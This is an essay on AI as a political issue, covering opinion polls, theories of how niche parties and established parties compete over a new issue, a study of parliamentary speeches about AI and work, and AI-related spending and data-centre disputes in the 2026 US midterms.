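Young adults are the most worried about AI's risks. According to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), a Gallup survey found that only 18% of Americans aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. Axios (2026) also reports a Harris poll from May that asked whether AI would damage the pay and job prospects of people like the respondent. Generation Z (roughly, people born from the late 1990s on) was the most pessimistic, with 42% expecting damage, followed by Generation X at 39%, baby boomers at 37% and millennials at 33%. Worry therefore doesn't fall steadily with age, though the youngest group's fears fit the fall in hiring of young workers. But an age group becomes a lasting political group only if its members keep their early grievances after most of them have found work.

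Eom and colleagues also asked moral questions, and people looked much more split into opposing sides on these than in the polling on regulation. About 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, while 50% disagreed. About 36% agreed that it would be irresponsible *not* to create AI. However, only 24% saw creating AI as a matter of right and wrong, and only 7% strongly agreed that it was wrong whatever its benefits.

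### Four beliefs about who wins

People can be equally worried about AI and still disagree about its effects. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) studied this disagreement by surveying 6,056 people, split almost equally between the United States and Canada, in November 2023. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and read about a company that used generative AI. They then predicted what would happen to the company's profits, the demand for its products, their quality and price, and its workers' skills, wages, hiring and inequality.

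Borwein and colleagues sorted the answers with latent class analysis. Eight questions with four possible answers each (increase, decrease, no change, don't know) allow 65,536 combinations, but people's answers to different questions are related. Someone who expects AI to reduce wages will probably expect it to reduce hiring too. Researchers who use the method assume that the population contains a few hidden types of people, each with its own probability of giving each answer, and a computer finds the types that best reproduce the real responses. The researchers have to choose the number of types, and Borwein and colleagues chose four because adding more improved the fit less and less.

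The largest group, called Substituters (37.5% of respondents), thought companies would profit while AI replaced workers' skills, lowered wages and hiring, raised prices and made products worse. Complementers (33.5%) expected AI to make workers better at their jobs and improve products, though they too tended to expect higher prices and less hiring. Uncertains (17%) mostly answered "don't know", and Skeptics (12%) thought AI would make little difference. Substituters were more likely to be women, middle-aged, white and rural, while Complementers were more likely to be men, younger, Black, urban and university-educated.

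Respondents could then pick up to three of ten policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers got the most support across the groups. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to want AI taxed and regulated, and to want less immigration, especially by low-skilled workers. Complementers more often chose education and retraining, but they also chose restricting trade more often, so the groups don't divide neatly into one that wants to protect jobs and one that wants to adapt to change. Their preferences overlapped enough that the headline finding of Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, which reported the same survey, was that supporters of every party ranked retraining first and regulation second.

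The link with parties differs between the two countries. In the United States, Substituters and Skeptics were both more likely than Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020. In Canada, Substituters were more likely to have voted in 2021 for the New Democratic Party, a left-wing party with close ties to the unions, and less likely to have voted Liberal. Both elections took place before ChatGPT existed, so opinions about ChatGPT can't have caused these votes. People who already supported these parties probably applied their general view of the economy to the new technology.

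*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), a news summary of the paper by Borwein and colleagues, concludes that AI "will not create a new political spectrum" and that current political debates will absorb it. Borwein and colleagues don't say this. They do write that beliefs about AI polarise voters along existing partisan lines, but they see this as an opening for politicians and call the issue's partisan leaning "far from settled". They think Trump's alliance with the big AI firms may change which party's voters hold which belief. If Republican politicians keep backing the firms, they might redirect their voters' anxieties towards immigration, while the New Democrats could attack AI's harms with little risk of losing supporters.

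These predictions all concern existing parties, so Dolan's conclusion may prove right. The survey couldn't test that conclusion, though, because it related beliefs to past votes for the major parties, which can't show whether anyone wanted a different party. In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (2026) announced a two-year project to track how these beliefs change.

The four groups are also categories the researchers created, and people don't call themselves Substituters. A 58-year-old in rural Ohio and a union member in Hamilton, Ontario, may give the same eight answers without knowing they have anything in common.

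### Important when someone asks

Asking people whether AI is important prompts them to think about it, and most will then say yes. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of American voters said it was essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But voters can say the same about hospitals and road repairs in the same survey without ranking any of these issues above the others. Gallup's tracking poll of the most important issues is a stricter test, and McGuire notes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI did not appear in it.

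In spring 2016, by comparison, 28% of Europeans named immigration among their country's two most important issues, nearly twice the share two years earlier. McGuire nevertheless predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election because its capabilities are advancing quickly. Public concern about an issue can rise that fast, but his prediction depends on voters feeling AI's effects by then.

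Almost 43% of respondents in a study by Battiston and colleagues said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% of the whole sample signed when given a link to a real one on Change.org. The researchers still see this as considerable potential, since 3% of American adults would be millions of signatures. Signing also takes some effort and is public. Just over half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, which called for both promoting the technology and protecting workers, and 36% chose the pessimistic one, so even the most motivated people in the sample were not mostly hostile to AI.

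Campaigns have tended to follow voters' priorities. The Verge's *AI backlash is coming for elections* reports that AI came up far less in most American campaigns than in public complaints, although more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats in an Ipsos poll wanted AI regulated and its development slowed.

### No second side

Support for AI regulation is so broad that a new party campaigning for it would have few opponents to organise against. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* describes an AI Policy Institute poll in which 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said the industry needed guardrails. If the two parties had equal numbers of supporters, about 52% of the supporters who wanted guardrails would be Democrats (82 / (82 + 77)). Knowing that someone wants AI regulated therefore barely helps predict which party they support.

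Political scientists call a goal that nearly everyone shares, such as low crime, a valence issue. Any party can promise it, so parties compete over who would deliver it best. If AI regulation is such an issue, a party founded on it could lose its main selling point as soon as a larger party copied its proposals, and voters would have little reason to see one another as opponents.

Broad agreement among voters doesn't by itself rule out a cleavage. Class became one even though workers outnumber employers. But employers have their own associations, and parties on the right have defended their interests for more than a century. Ordinary voters who support AI, including the 8% of Americans who find it exciting, have no comparable organisations or party. Some of AI's advocates see this as a problem. Writers in City Journal, alarmed by local bans on data centres, call for "a new, pro-AI majority"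 and a new politics to build it.

Polling may also hide some of the disagreement. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), which draws on a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, criticises public debate about AI for still sorting people crudely into for and against. "Regulation" is similarly vague. It could mean labels on fake videos, a tax on automation or a ban on training larger models, so people who support regulation may disagree about a particular bill. If a country had to choose between the tax and the ban, some of the 82% and the 77% would probably end up on opposite sides.

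### When parties supply the sides

Most people take cues on new subjects from politicians they already trust, so a subject on which voters agree can divide them once party leaders disagree. Party leaders have already begun to disagree about AI. Hunter (2026), in *Political Ideology, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Labor Markets*, analysed interviews, speeches and debates by party members in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) from 2016 to 2025. Their ideology significantly affected how concerned they were about AI-related job losses and how far they wanted regulation to protect workers. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such effect among the public. The two studies cover different countries and slightly different questions, but they suggest that politicians have divided over AI sooner than voters have.

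Politicians may expect AI to have different effects than voters do. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, a study of 1,100 local Canadian politicians and 5,510 of their constituents, found systematic differences in how the two groups expected AI to affect companies, consumers and workers.

Voters in the United States show signs of following their leaders. In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, December 2024) still described Democrats as generally optimistic about AI and Republicans as more sceptical when it threatened jobs. By 2025 the gap in Pew's figures had closed, with 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans more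 concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* also reports that the two sides differed in how much they trusted the United States or the EU to regulate AI.

A gap then opened in the other direction, with Democrats more negative about AI than Republicans. In the Harris poll of May 2026, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) reports from the same survey that the two parties' supporters viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them.

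The most obvious change between these polls is that Trump returned to office and embraced the AI industry. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects the parties to move further apart, with Democrats campaigning against AI and big technology companies over jobs while Republicans stress blue-collar job growth and good economic headlines. Axios offers another explanation, that young people lean left and are worried about entry-level jobs. Both explanations may be true. The polls also asked different questions, and a Republican whose opinion of AI has improved may still be worried about it. Eom and colleagues found that the two parties' supporters were similarly concerned about AI's risks as late as October 2025.

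Investors and employees of AI companies are too few to matter as voters, but their money could help create the missing pro-AI side. They can fund advertising and candidates, and they could persuade people who find AI useful that somebody is trying to take it away.

The main evidence against expecting political cues to divide people over AI is an experiment by Battiston and colleagues. They showed respondents an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced political statement about AI and automation, or none. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each mainly moved people who had started with the opposite view, so opinions converged. Respondents who read the optimistic or the balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues suggest this is why politicians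 hesitate to campaign on AI. But they wrote the statements as speeches by fictitious politicians, so the experiment couldn't show how a Republican reacts to Trump or a Canadian union member to the New Democrats, and cues from one's own party leader are the kind that usually move opinion.

Politicians on the British left give voters conflicting signals about AI. According to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*, the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair called AI "the thing" that would decide which economies rise and fall, and the Green politician Zack Polanski questioned Blair's ties to the technology sector. As the headline indicates, Labour's voters are the heaviest users of AI. If the Greens became the party of doubt about AI and Labour the party of adoption, they would compete for many of the same graduates, and each side of the issue would already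 have an established party.

Cues from existing parties mostly lead people to adjust their view of AI to fit the party they already support. This partisan sorting makes disagreement about AI more visible but leaves the old parties in place. People with an identity based on AI would keep their view even when their party changed its own. The best place to look for them is among Republican voters who think AI replaces workers, because Borwein and colleagues expect a large share of the party's voters to keep believing this whatever its leaders say.

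## How established parties take up a new issue

Voters who worry about AI have a reason to support a new party only if it offers something the existing parties don't. Public concern alone is a poor guide to whether they will. *An Analysis of Niche Party Fortunes in Western Europe* (Meguid 2009) compares Germany with Denmark, where people cared just as much about the environment. Between 1970 and 2000, the German Greens won up to 8.3% of the vote, while the Danish Greens never got more than 1.4%. The legal threshold doesn't explain the gap, since a party needed only 2% of the vote to enter parliament in Denmark, compared with 5% in Germany. A more likely reason is that other parties on the Danish left, especially the Socialist People's Party, were already campaigning on the environment.

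### Issue ownership

Issue ownership is voters' belief that one party is the most competent or committed on an issue. Voters have traditionally trusted conservative parties on law and order, for example, and left-wing parties on welfare. A party gains when voters are thinking about an issue it owns, so parties compete partly over which issues an election campaign focuses on.

A party can own an issue in the sense that voters think it would handle the problem best, or just in the sense that it is the first party they think of. In the first sense, green parties own the environment much more than radical right parties own immigration. In surveys from Austria, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, 42% of the people who named the environment as one of the two most important problems thought a green party was best able to deal with it. Only 16% of those who named immigration thought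 the same of a radical right party.

No party owns AI as an issue yet, and it may be hard for any party to do so. Koenig asks whether AI is a distinct political issue, since it touches so many established policy areas. A parent worried about AI-written homework, a translator worried about her job and a general worried about Chinese drones could each turn to the party they already trust on schools, work or defence. A party that campaigned on AI as a whole would have to persuade all three that they shared a problem.

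### Ignore, copy or attack

The economist Anthony Downs pictured parties as points on a line from left to right, with each voter choosing the nearest. On that view a large party can take votes from a small one only by moving closer to it, and parties at the other end of the line hardly matter. Meguid (2005), in *Competition Between Unequals*, argues that large parties can also change how much voters care about an issue and whom they trust on it. Her subject is niche parties, which compete mainly on issues outside the main economic contest. Large parties can ignore a niche party's issue, adopt the niche party's position or oppose it:

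| Large party's response | Salience of the issue | Ownership of the issue | Niche party's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive (ignores it) | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Accommodative (copies the position) | Rises | Moves towards the large party | Falls |
| Adversarial (opposes the position) | Rises | Niche party's claim grows stronger | Rises |

As an invented example, suppose AI decides the vote of 10% of the electorate and 60% of those people trust a new AI party most, so the party wins 6% of the vote. If the large parties stay silent and AI therefore decides only 3% of votes, the new party wins 1.8%. If a large party copies the new party's policy, AI may decide 15% of votes, but perhaps only 20% of those voters still prefer the new party, so it wins 3%. If a large party attacks the policy, AI may also decide 15% of votes, but with 70% of those voters siding with the new party, it wins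 10.5%.

Despite these figures, attacking a niche party can make sense if it takes its votes from someone else. Meguid explains the rise of the Front National in France under the title "The enemy of my enemy is my friend". The French Socialists kept immigration in the news by denouncing the party, and much of the electoral damage fell on their main rival, the mainstream right. Her account differs most from Downs's here, because the Socialists were far from the Front National on the left-right line. Her example of a party that larger ones contained is the British Greens, whose vote fell from about 15% in the 1989 European election to about 3% in the next one, after the Conservatives and Labour had both adopted environmental policies.

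When two large parties respond to an AI party in opposite ways, the outcome depends on which responds more strongly. If one adopts the AI party's policy, this can offset the publicity that the AI party gets from the other's attacks.

Meguid tested the model on the votes of green and radical right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. The behaviour of the large parties was a better explanation of where and when niche parties succeeded than electoral institutions, social conditions or Downs's theory. But large parties are more likely to ignore a party that is already struggling, so some of the apparent effect of ignoring it may be due to its existing weakness.

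Social Europe argues that ignoring a new issue also fails unless the issue is unimportant or about to fade. Otherwise the large parties let the newcomer become the party associated with the issue, and voters who care about it have nowhere else to go. Copying the newcomer's policy has worked less well than the model predicts, at least on immigration. In Western European elections up to 2017, mainstream parties that moved towards the radical right did not generally reduce its vote, and if anything they lost more voters to it. Once voters firmly connect an issue with one party, a rival that adopts the same policy may only draw attention to that party.

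### Why immigration and the environment work differently

The environment is largely a valence issue, since few people favour pollution. Immigration is a positional issue, because voters' preferences range from open borders to no immigration. This difference affects how large parties respond after a niche party succeeds.

The evidence comes from 521 manifestos that mainstream parties in 16 Western European countries published between 1980 and 2011. Coders had sorted the statements in each manifesto by topic, so one can calculate how much a party talked about a subject (its salience) and which side the party took. If 1% of a manifesto praises multiculturalism and 3% criticises it, salience is the sum, 4. The party's position is the difference divided by the sum, (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, where 1 would mean that every statement about multiculturalism was critical.

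After the radical right gained votes, mainstream parties moved against immigration and talked about it more. Right-wing parties and parties that had lost votes at the previous election reacted most. After greens gained votes, mainstream parties did not significantly change their position on the environment, but they talked about it less, and conservatives cut back more than the left did. Drawing attention to the environment would only have helped the greens, whom voters trust most on it. Conservatives could gain from talking about immigration, because many voters who were left-wing on economics disliked immigration and had been voting for the left.

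Comparing whole countries could easily give the opposite answer on the environment, because where everyone cares about pollution, the greens are strong and every party talks about it. The manifesto figures avoid this by comparing each party with its own past. They are weaker evidence on immigration, because mainstream parties' talk about it also predicted later gains for the radical right, so each may cause the other. *Radical right success and mainstream parties' anti-immigrant policy shifts* (Abou-Chadi and Krause, 2018) deals with this problem by comparing elections in which a radical right party just cleared the legal threshold for entering parliament with elections in which it just missed, a difference that is largely due to chance. It finds that mainstream parties did move against immigration when a radical right party succeeded.

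As a political issue, AI regulation in general looks like the environment, because most voters in every party want it. A party that voters associated with AI regulation might therefore find that larger parties talked less about AI instead of copying its policies, which would disappoint founders who wanted to change policy. A ban on training more powerful models looks more like immigration, because large parties would have to support or oppose it, and either position would displease some of their own voters.

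### Parties that raise what others avoid

Meguid explains what happens to a niche party once it has an issue. The political scientists Sara Hobolt and Catherine de Vries ask who raises new issues. Their paper *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition* (2015) defines issue entrepreneurship as campaigning on a subject that other parties have largely ignored, while taking a position well away from the mainstream. Parties that are doing well avoid this because it can split them, put off some of their voters and frighten away coalition partners.

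Parties that are losing under the present arrangement have less to fear from raising a new issue. They may never have held office, may have just lost votes, or may be too far from the centre on the main left–right questions to influence policy. But even a losing party needs an issue on which its own members agree and its position is close to the average voter's. Hobolt and de Vries tested this argument on European integration in 14 party systems between 1984 and 2006 and found strong support for it. In an earlier paper, *When dimensions collide*, De Vries and Hobolt (2012) found that parties that used this strategy did better at elections.

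An issue is most useful to an outsider when it divides the governing parties. American political scientists call this a wedge issue. It has to fall outside the usual left–right argument, because parties hold their members together and choose coalition partners on that basis. In Denmark, the mainstream right stood to gain votes by campaigning on immigration, but held back while governing with the Social Liberals, who disagreed with it.

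van de Wardt, de Vries and Hobolt (2014), in *Exploiting the cracks*, looked at how 215 parties in 14 Western European countries treated European integration between 1984 and 2010. Only parties with no experience of government took advantage of splits inside the governing parties. An established opposition party expects to need those same parties as partners one day, and they would remember. This is a real advantage for newcomers in countries with coalition governments. It is worth less where one party usually governs alone, because there the main opposition party has every reason to use a wedge issue itself.

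Larger parties can still copy a newcomer's issue once it proves popular. In *Political entrepreneurs*, De Vries and Hobolt compare parties to firms and argue that successful challengers combine a new issue with attacks on the political establishment. According to Bocconi University, where de Vries teaches, the attacks are meant to stop dominant parties from copying the new issue. For example, a governing party can quickly adopt a challenger's proposal to tax automation, but it can't convincingly accuse governing parties of being beholden to AI companies.

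Dominant parties have defences besides imitation. A reviewer for LSE (2021) describes how they move to the political centre to reach more voters, keep awkward subjects off the agenda and remind people of their experience in government. Appealing to experience could work well on AI, which voters find complicated, but it would work less well after a serious accident that a government had failed to prevent.

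### AI in 33 parliaments

The best evidence on what existing parties are doing about AI comes from Chueri and Törnberg, who assembled 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, from Kenya and Chile to Japan and the United States. A multilingual search for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 candidates. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then identified 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. It recorded whether each speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done. Chueri and Törnberg didn't tell the model the speaker's party, though this is often clear from the speech itself.

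The researchers checked the model against 728 speeches that people had coded. On the main set of 538, the model agreed with the lead coder 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. On a second set of 190, which they had filled with difficult cases, agreement with another coder fell to 85.8%. This accuracy is good enough for comparing large groups of parties, but a single party's result could depend on a few speeches.

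The share of speeches mentioning AI and related technologies rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these shares shows that speeches about AI and work rose from roughly 0.2% to 0.6% of all speeches, which is still only about one in 175. Meguid would expect such low salience when large parties are ignoring an issue, though they may simply not have addressed it yet.

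Party families (parties in different countries with similar ideologies) differed little in how often they raised AI but a great deal in what they said about it. About nine in ten speeches from the radical left that took a clear view presented AI as a threat to work. For liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right, 80–86% presented it as an opportunity, and about a third mentioned a threat. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, while Greens leaned towards threat.

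Responses followed from these views, so enablement accounted for 55.2% of mentions and regulation for 21.8%. Only the radical left mainly wanted restriction. Greens were evenly split, and every other party family, including the radical right, leaned towards enablement. All families mentioned training at similar rates.

The largest share of proposed regulation, 36.1%, was about copyright, the creative industries and the media. Safeguards against job displacement made up 27.2%, so only about 6% of all proposed responses were rules to stop AI from taking people's jobs. Monitoring and management by algorithm, together with platform work and human oversight, made up 13.0% of regulation. Speakers mentioned compensation only 125 times, and nearly two-thirds of those mentions were about income support, with the rest about shorter working hours. Job loss and lost income accounted for 53.1% of what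 speakers said about threats, but members of parliament often described a problem with jobs and then proposed measures on other subjects.

Parties in government were somewhat more likely to present AI as an opportunity, and opposition parties were more likely to want restriction. These are associations, and Chueri and Törnberg don't claim that taking office changes a party's position. But a party that campaigned against AI may find faster growth more attractive once it has to fund hospitals.

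The findings cover only AI at work. Speeches about extinction, deepfakes or a data centre's water use counted only if they also related to jobs or the workplace. The data come from lower-house debates in countries with usable records, and speeches don't necessarily lead to laws. The data are also less useful for studying new parties, because about 14.5% of the AI-work speeches fell outside the seven party families compared, unusual parties are the hardest to assign to a family, and parties without seats don't appear.

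### What parties put in writing

In *New Issue, Old Topics*, Anne Goldmann and Kristina Weissenbach conclude that AI reinforced existing divisions between parties rather than disrupting them. They read manifestos for the 2024 European Parliament elections from European-level parties and parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, and interviewed members of the Parliament. Left-leaning parties concentrated on regulation and social effects and right-leaning ones on economic opportunity, but they agreed on ethics, transparency and keeping humans at the centre.

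The consensus may exist partly because the parties' positions are vague. The German Social Democrats demanded that the development and use of AI follow "European values" but, the Berlin internet institute HIIG notes, didn't define them. They discussed AI under employees' rights, while the Christian Democrats dealt with digital policy under the economy and security. Each party placed AI under subjects on which its voters already trusted the party. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the ways the European Parliament talked about AI barely changed between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT came out, so politicians there had settled how to talk about AI before most voters had used it.

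Parties' wider views on digital technology fit the old left–right line less neatly. Twenty-five manifestos from France, Germany, Italy and Spain, written for national elections between 2019 and 2022, contain three main positions. Liberals, the German Christian Democrats and radical right parties such as the Alternative for Germany and Brothers of Italy all treat technology as a driver of market competition. A second position, common among greens and some social democrats, accepts the market but wants the state to spread the benefits. Germany's Left party and France Unbowed take the most radical position, wanting to break the power of the big platforms and cut the working week to 30 and 32 hours respectively.

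Green and social democratic parties stood on average 28% further to the right on the digital economy than on the economy in general. Voters who assume that a left-wing party will be tough on technology companies may therefore be wrong. France's National Rally and Spain's Vox wrote too little on the subject to be classified. All of this predates ChatGPT, and the digital economy is much broader than AI. Guglielmo, a political scientist at the University of Valencia, also covers AI in newer work. He treats what parties say about AI as part of their wider political projects, not as a separate ideological field.

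### Who could claim automation

Promises to protect workers from AI win less support than promises to protect them from foreign competition. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*, ran an experiment in ten countries to test which messages about technological change appeal most to workers, and how they compare with messages about other causes of job loss. Each participant read an extract from a candidate's speech promising to protect workers from offshoring (moving jobs abroad), from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. The speech also used populist language, populist language with ethnic nationalism, or neither.

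People were less keen on protecting workers from technology than from the other two causes of job loss. But workers who felt vulnerable to technology liked the candidates' messages whatever the rhetoric, with or without nationalist language. In principle, then, a social democrat, a green or someone from a new party could appeal to them as well as the radical right could. The support would come from a minority who feel threatened, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of them would switch parties over the issue.

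In an American experiment described by McGill University, people thought politicians had a duty to prevent layoffs caused by automation or offshoring, but not those caused by ordinary bankruptcies. Only offshoring, however, made them want leaders who would use force or ignore the rules. Foreigners are a much more satisfying culprit for politicians to blame than a machine that a local firm bought to stay in business.

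This helps to explain why radical right parties have not taken up the subject, even though many workers exposed to automation vote for them. Economic nationalists agree about limiting imports but disagree about limiting automation, so a leader who attacks automation divides them. Nationalists are also likely to fear falling behind China in AI, which gives them a reason to want more of it. These parties could change their position if voters came to see AI as foreign, which would be easy enough in most of Europe because the leading systems come from the United States and China.

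### Positions that are taken and positions that are free

Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats, the radical right and a large share of social democrats already support faster AI adoption. These parties usually govern, so a new pro-AI party would only repeat what ministers already say.

The radical left wants to restrict AI on behalf of workers, as do some of the greens. In theory it is also the obvious issue entrepreneur, because its members agree about AI, most of its parties have little experience in government, and its view on regulation is close to public opinion. But in Chueri and Törnberg's figures, the radical left and the greens spoke about AI and work no more often than anyone else, and possibly a little less. A new left-wing party could try to campaign on the issue, but the radical left could respond by talking more about the position it already holds.

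Social democrats look more exposed because some of their speakers describe AI as a danger to workers and ask for rules, while others describe it as a source of growth and ask for investment. A challenger party without government experience can exploit this kind of split, much as such parties did over European integration. A strike over AI at a large public employer would make the split visible if a social democratic minister were negotiating for the employer.

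Almost no party campaigns on compensating people displaced by AI, but a new party would struggle to claim the issue. Voters already associate unemployment benefits and shorter hours with the established left, which could adopt the issue as soon as enough unemployed people asked for it. A new party that campaigned on a basic income for people displaced by AI would face, almost from the start, what Meguid calls an accommodative strategy, in which an established party adopts the new party's position.

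The clearest gap in parliament is for a party that would restrict AI to protect workers and is also conservative or nationalist on immigration and culture. Many voters who are vulnerable to automation already support the radical right because of immigration, though it isn't offering them restrictions on AI. A new party could win them over only if they cared more about AI than about immigration. If they ever did, the radical right could change its position on AI faster than a new party could find candidates.

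The parliamentary speeches don't show whether any established party has taken up the demand to halt or slow the most powerful AI because it could cause a catastrophe, since this demand need not involve work. The demand doesn't fit the left–right argument and is far from what the parties that usually govern want, which are two of the features De Vries and Hobolt look for, but its salience is low. Governments courting AI investment have good reason to ignore a small party that makes this demand, and will probably keep ignoring it until they lose votes by doing so.

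## The United States in 2026: AI politics inside two parties

American elections leave little room for new parties, because the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat. Disputes over AI therefore take place mostly inside the Democratic and Republican parties. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026, halfway through Donald Trump's term, are the fullest test so far of how these disputes affect votes. Democrats won control of Congress, flipping more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. Almost every town that voted on data centres voted against them. Not all outsiders benefited from the swing, and Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska, lost to the Republican Pete Ricketts.

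In the spring, only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters. By June, more than 200 data centres were being built in competitive House districts, according to Allen and Baustin (2026), *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way*. Opposition to data centres rose from 49% in an Annenberg poll early in the year to 61% in the summer, as PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports.

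### The line through each party

Saunders draws American politics on two axes, with economic views running from left to right and social views from liberal at the top to conservative at the bottom. In 1960 the line between the parties was nearly vertical, because they disagreed mainly about economics. On his admittedly rough picture, the line has since turned by about ninety degrees. By 2024 it was close to horizontal and roughly followed the education divide. The dispute over AI cuts across this line, which gives Saunders four groups:

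| | Hostile to AI or its companies | In favour of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, trade unions | The investor Reid Hoffman, Governor Gavin Newsom of California |
| Republicans | Senator Josh Hawley, the activist Steve Bannon | Vice President JD Vance, the investor Marc Andreessen |

These are politicians, donors and activists, and Saunders leaves open whether voters divide in the same way. The two hostile groups make a similar complaint. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), both Hawley and Warren say a handful of companies hold too much economic and political power. But Warren's allies want to block mergers, while Hawley wants to change the law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what users post.

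"Pro-AI" can also mean two different things: wanting AI to spread, or wanting the state to leave AI companies alone. Saunders counts Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman with a bill for an "AI dividend", among the pro-AI Democrats. Bores wanted AI to spread, but he also wanted the state to regulate AI companies. The AI industry's largest political network spent more than $8 million to keep him out of Congress because he had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety.

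Republicans had the more public quarrel. Trump has made data centres central to his race with China and says he would want one if he were a governor or mayor. Humans First, a group chaired by a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement, organised protests against them in the name of an "America First AI policy". Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* quotes a source who denied that anyone in the group had influence in the White House, and some conservatives accuse it of being a front for the left. Opposition from Republican candidates was harder to dismiss. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had once called his state the epicentre of AI development, but by the summer he wanted to restrict data centres in rural areas and end their tax breaks. Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for Wyoming's House seat after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban. Axios' *Data center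 uproar scrambles the midterm election* describes both cases, along with Trump's attempt to contain the damage by getting Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to sign a pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their projects need.

Democrats disagreed about how strictly to limit data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres (the largest kind), the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, had wanted three years and toured the state to press Hochul to sign a stricter law. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thinks a national ban would be a mistake because some places want the development.

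### What the money bought

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) sorts the people active in American AI politics into six factions. Three of them spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money directly to candidates.

| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Competitive races in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25m each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25m) | Light regulation under one federal law that overrides the states | Lost its three main bets |
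| Public First | The AI company Anthropic ($40m), its chief executive and researchers | Binding safety rules for the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI-industry money toxic for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The first two networks draw on the same industry. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks their rivalry grew out of a 2024 California bill on advanced AI. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version, Newsom vetoed it, and Anthropic later backed other state laws. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future.

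Groups that want more AI regulation overtook those that want light regulation in spending during the year. An April snapshot of the tracker run by Transformer (2026), a publication about AI, shows $3.6 million from the first camp and $8.2 million from the second. By 6 November, Gage reports from the same tracker, the first had spent $44.4 million and the second $27.9 million, or $72.3 million in all. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two trackers presumably count slightly different groups. Both totals are less than half of the $170 million that the cryptocurrency industry spent, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026).

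More than two-fifths of the pro-regulation money went into one race, the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups that favour regulation spent $19 million for Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. (Stan's figure of about $15 million for Bores covers the Public First network alone.) Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote, helped by $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", then promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores, so the top two candidates offered voters little choice on AI policy. In polling by Blue Rose Research, AI had gained more in importance to voters than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

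Kovacevich thinks the networks were mainly signaling to other politicians that legislators who propose rules without consulting the industry can expect attacks, and that those who champion safety can expect help. That may work even when the candidate loses, but the signal from November was confusing. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future, which is funded by the industry, backed the winning Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First, which supports AI safety, backed his Republican opponent. This is the reverse of what the party leaders' positions would suggest.

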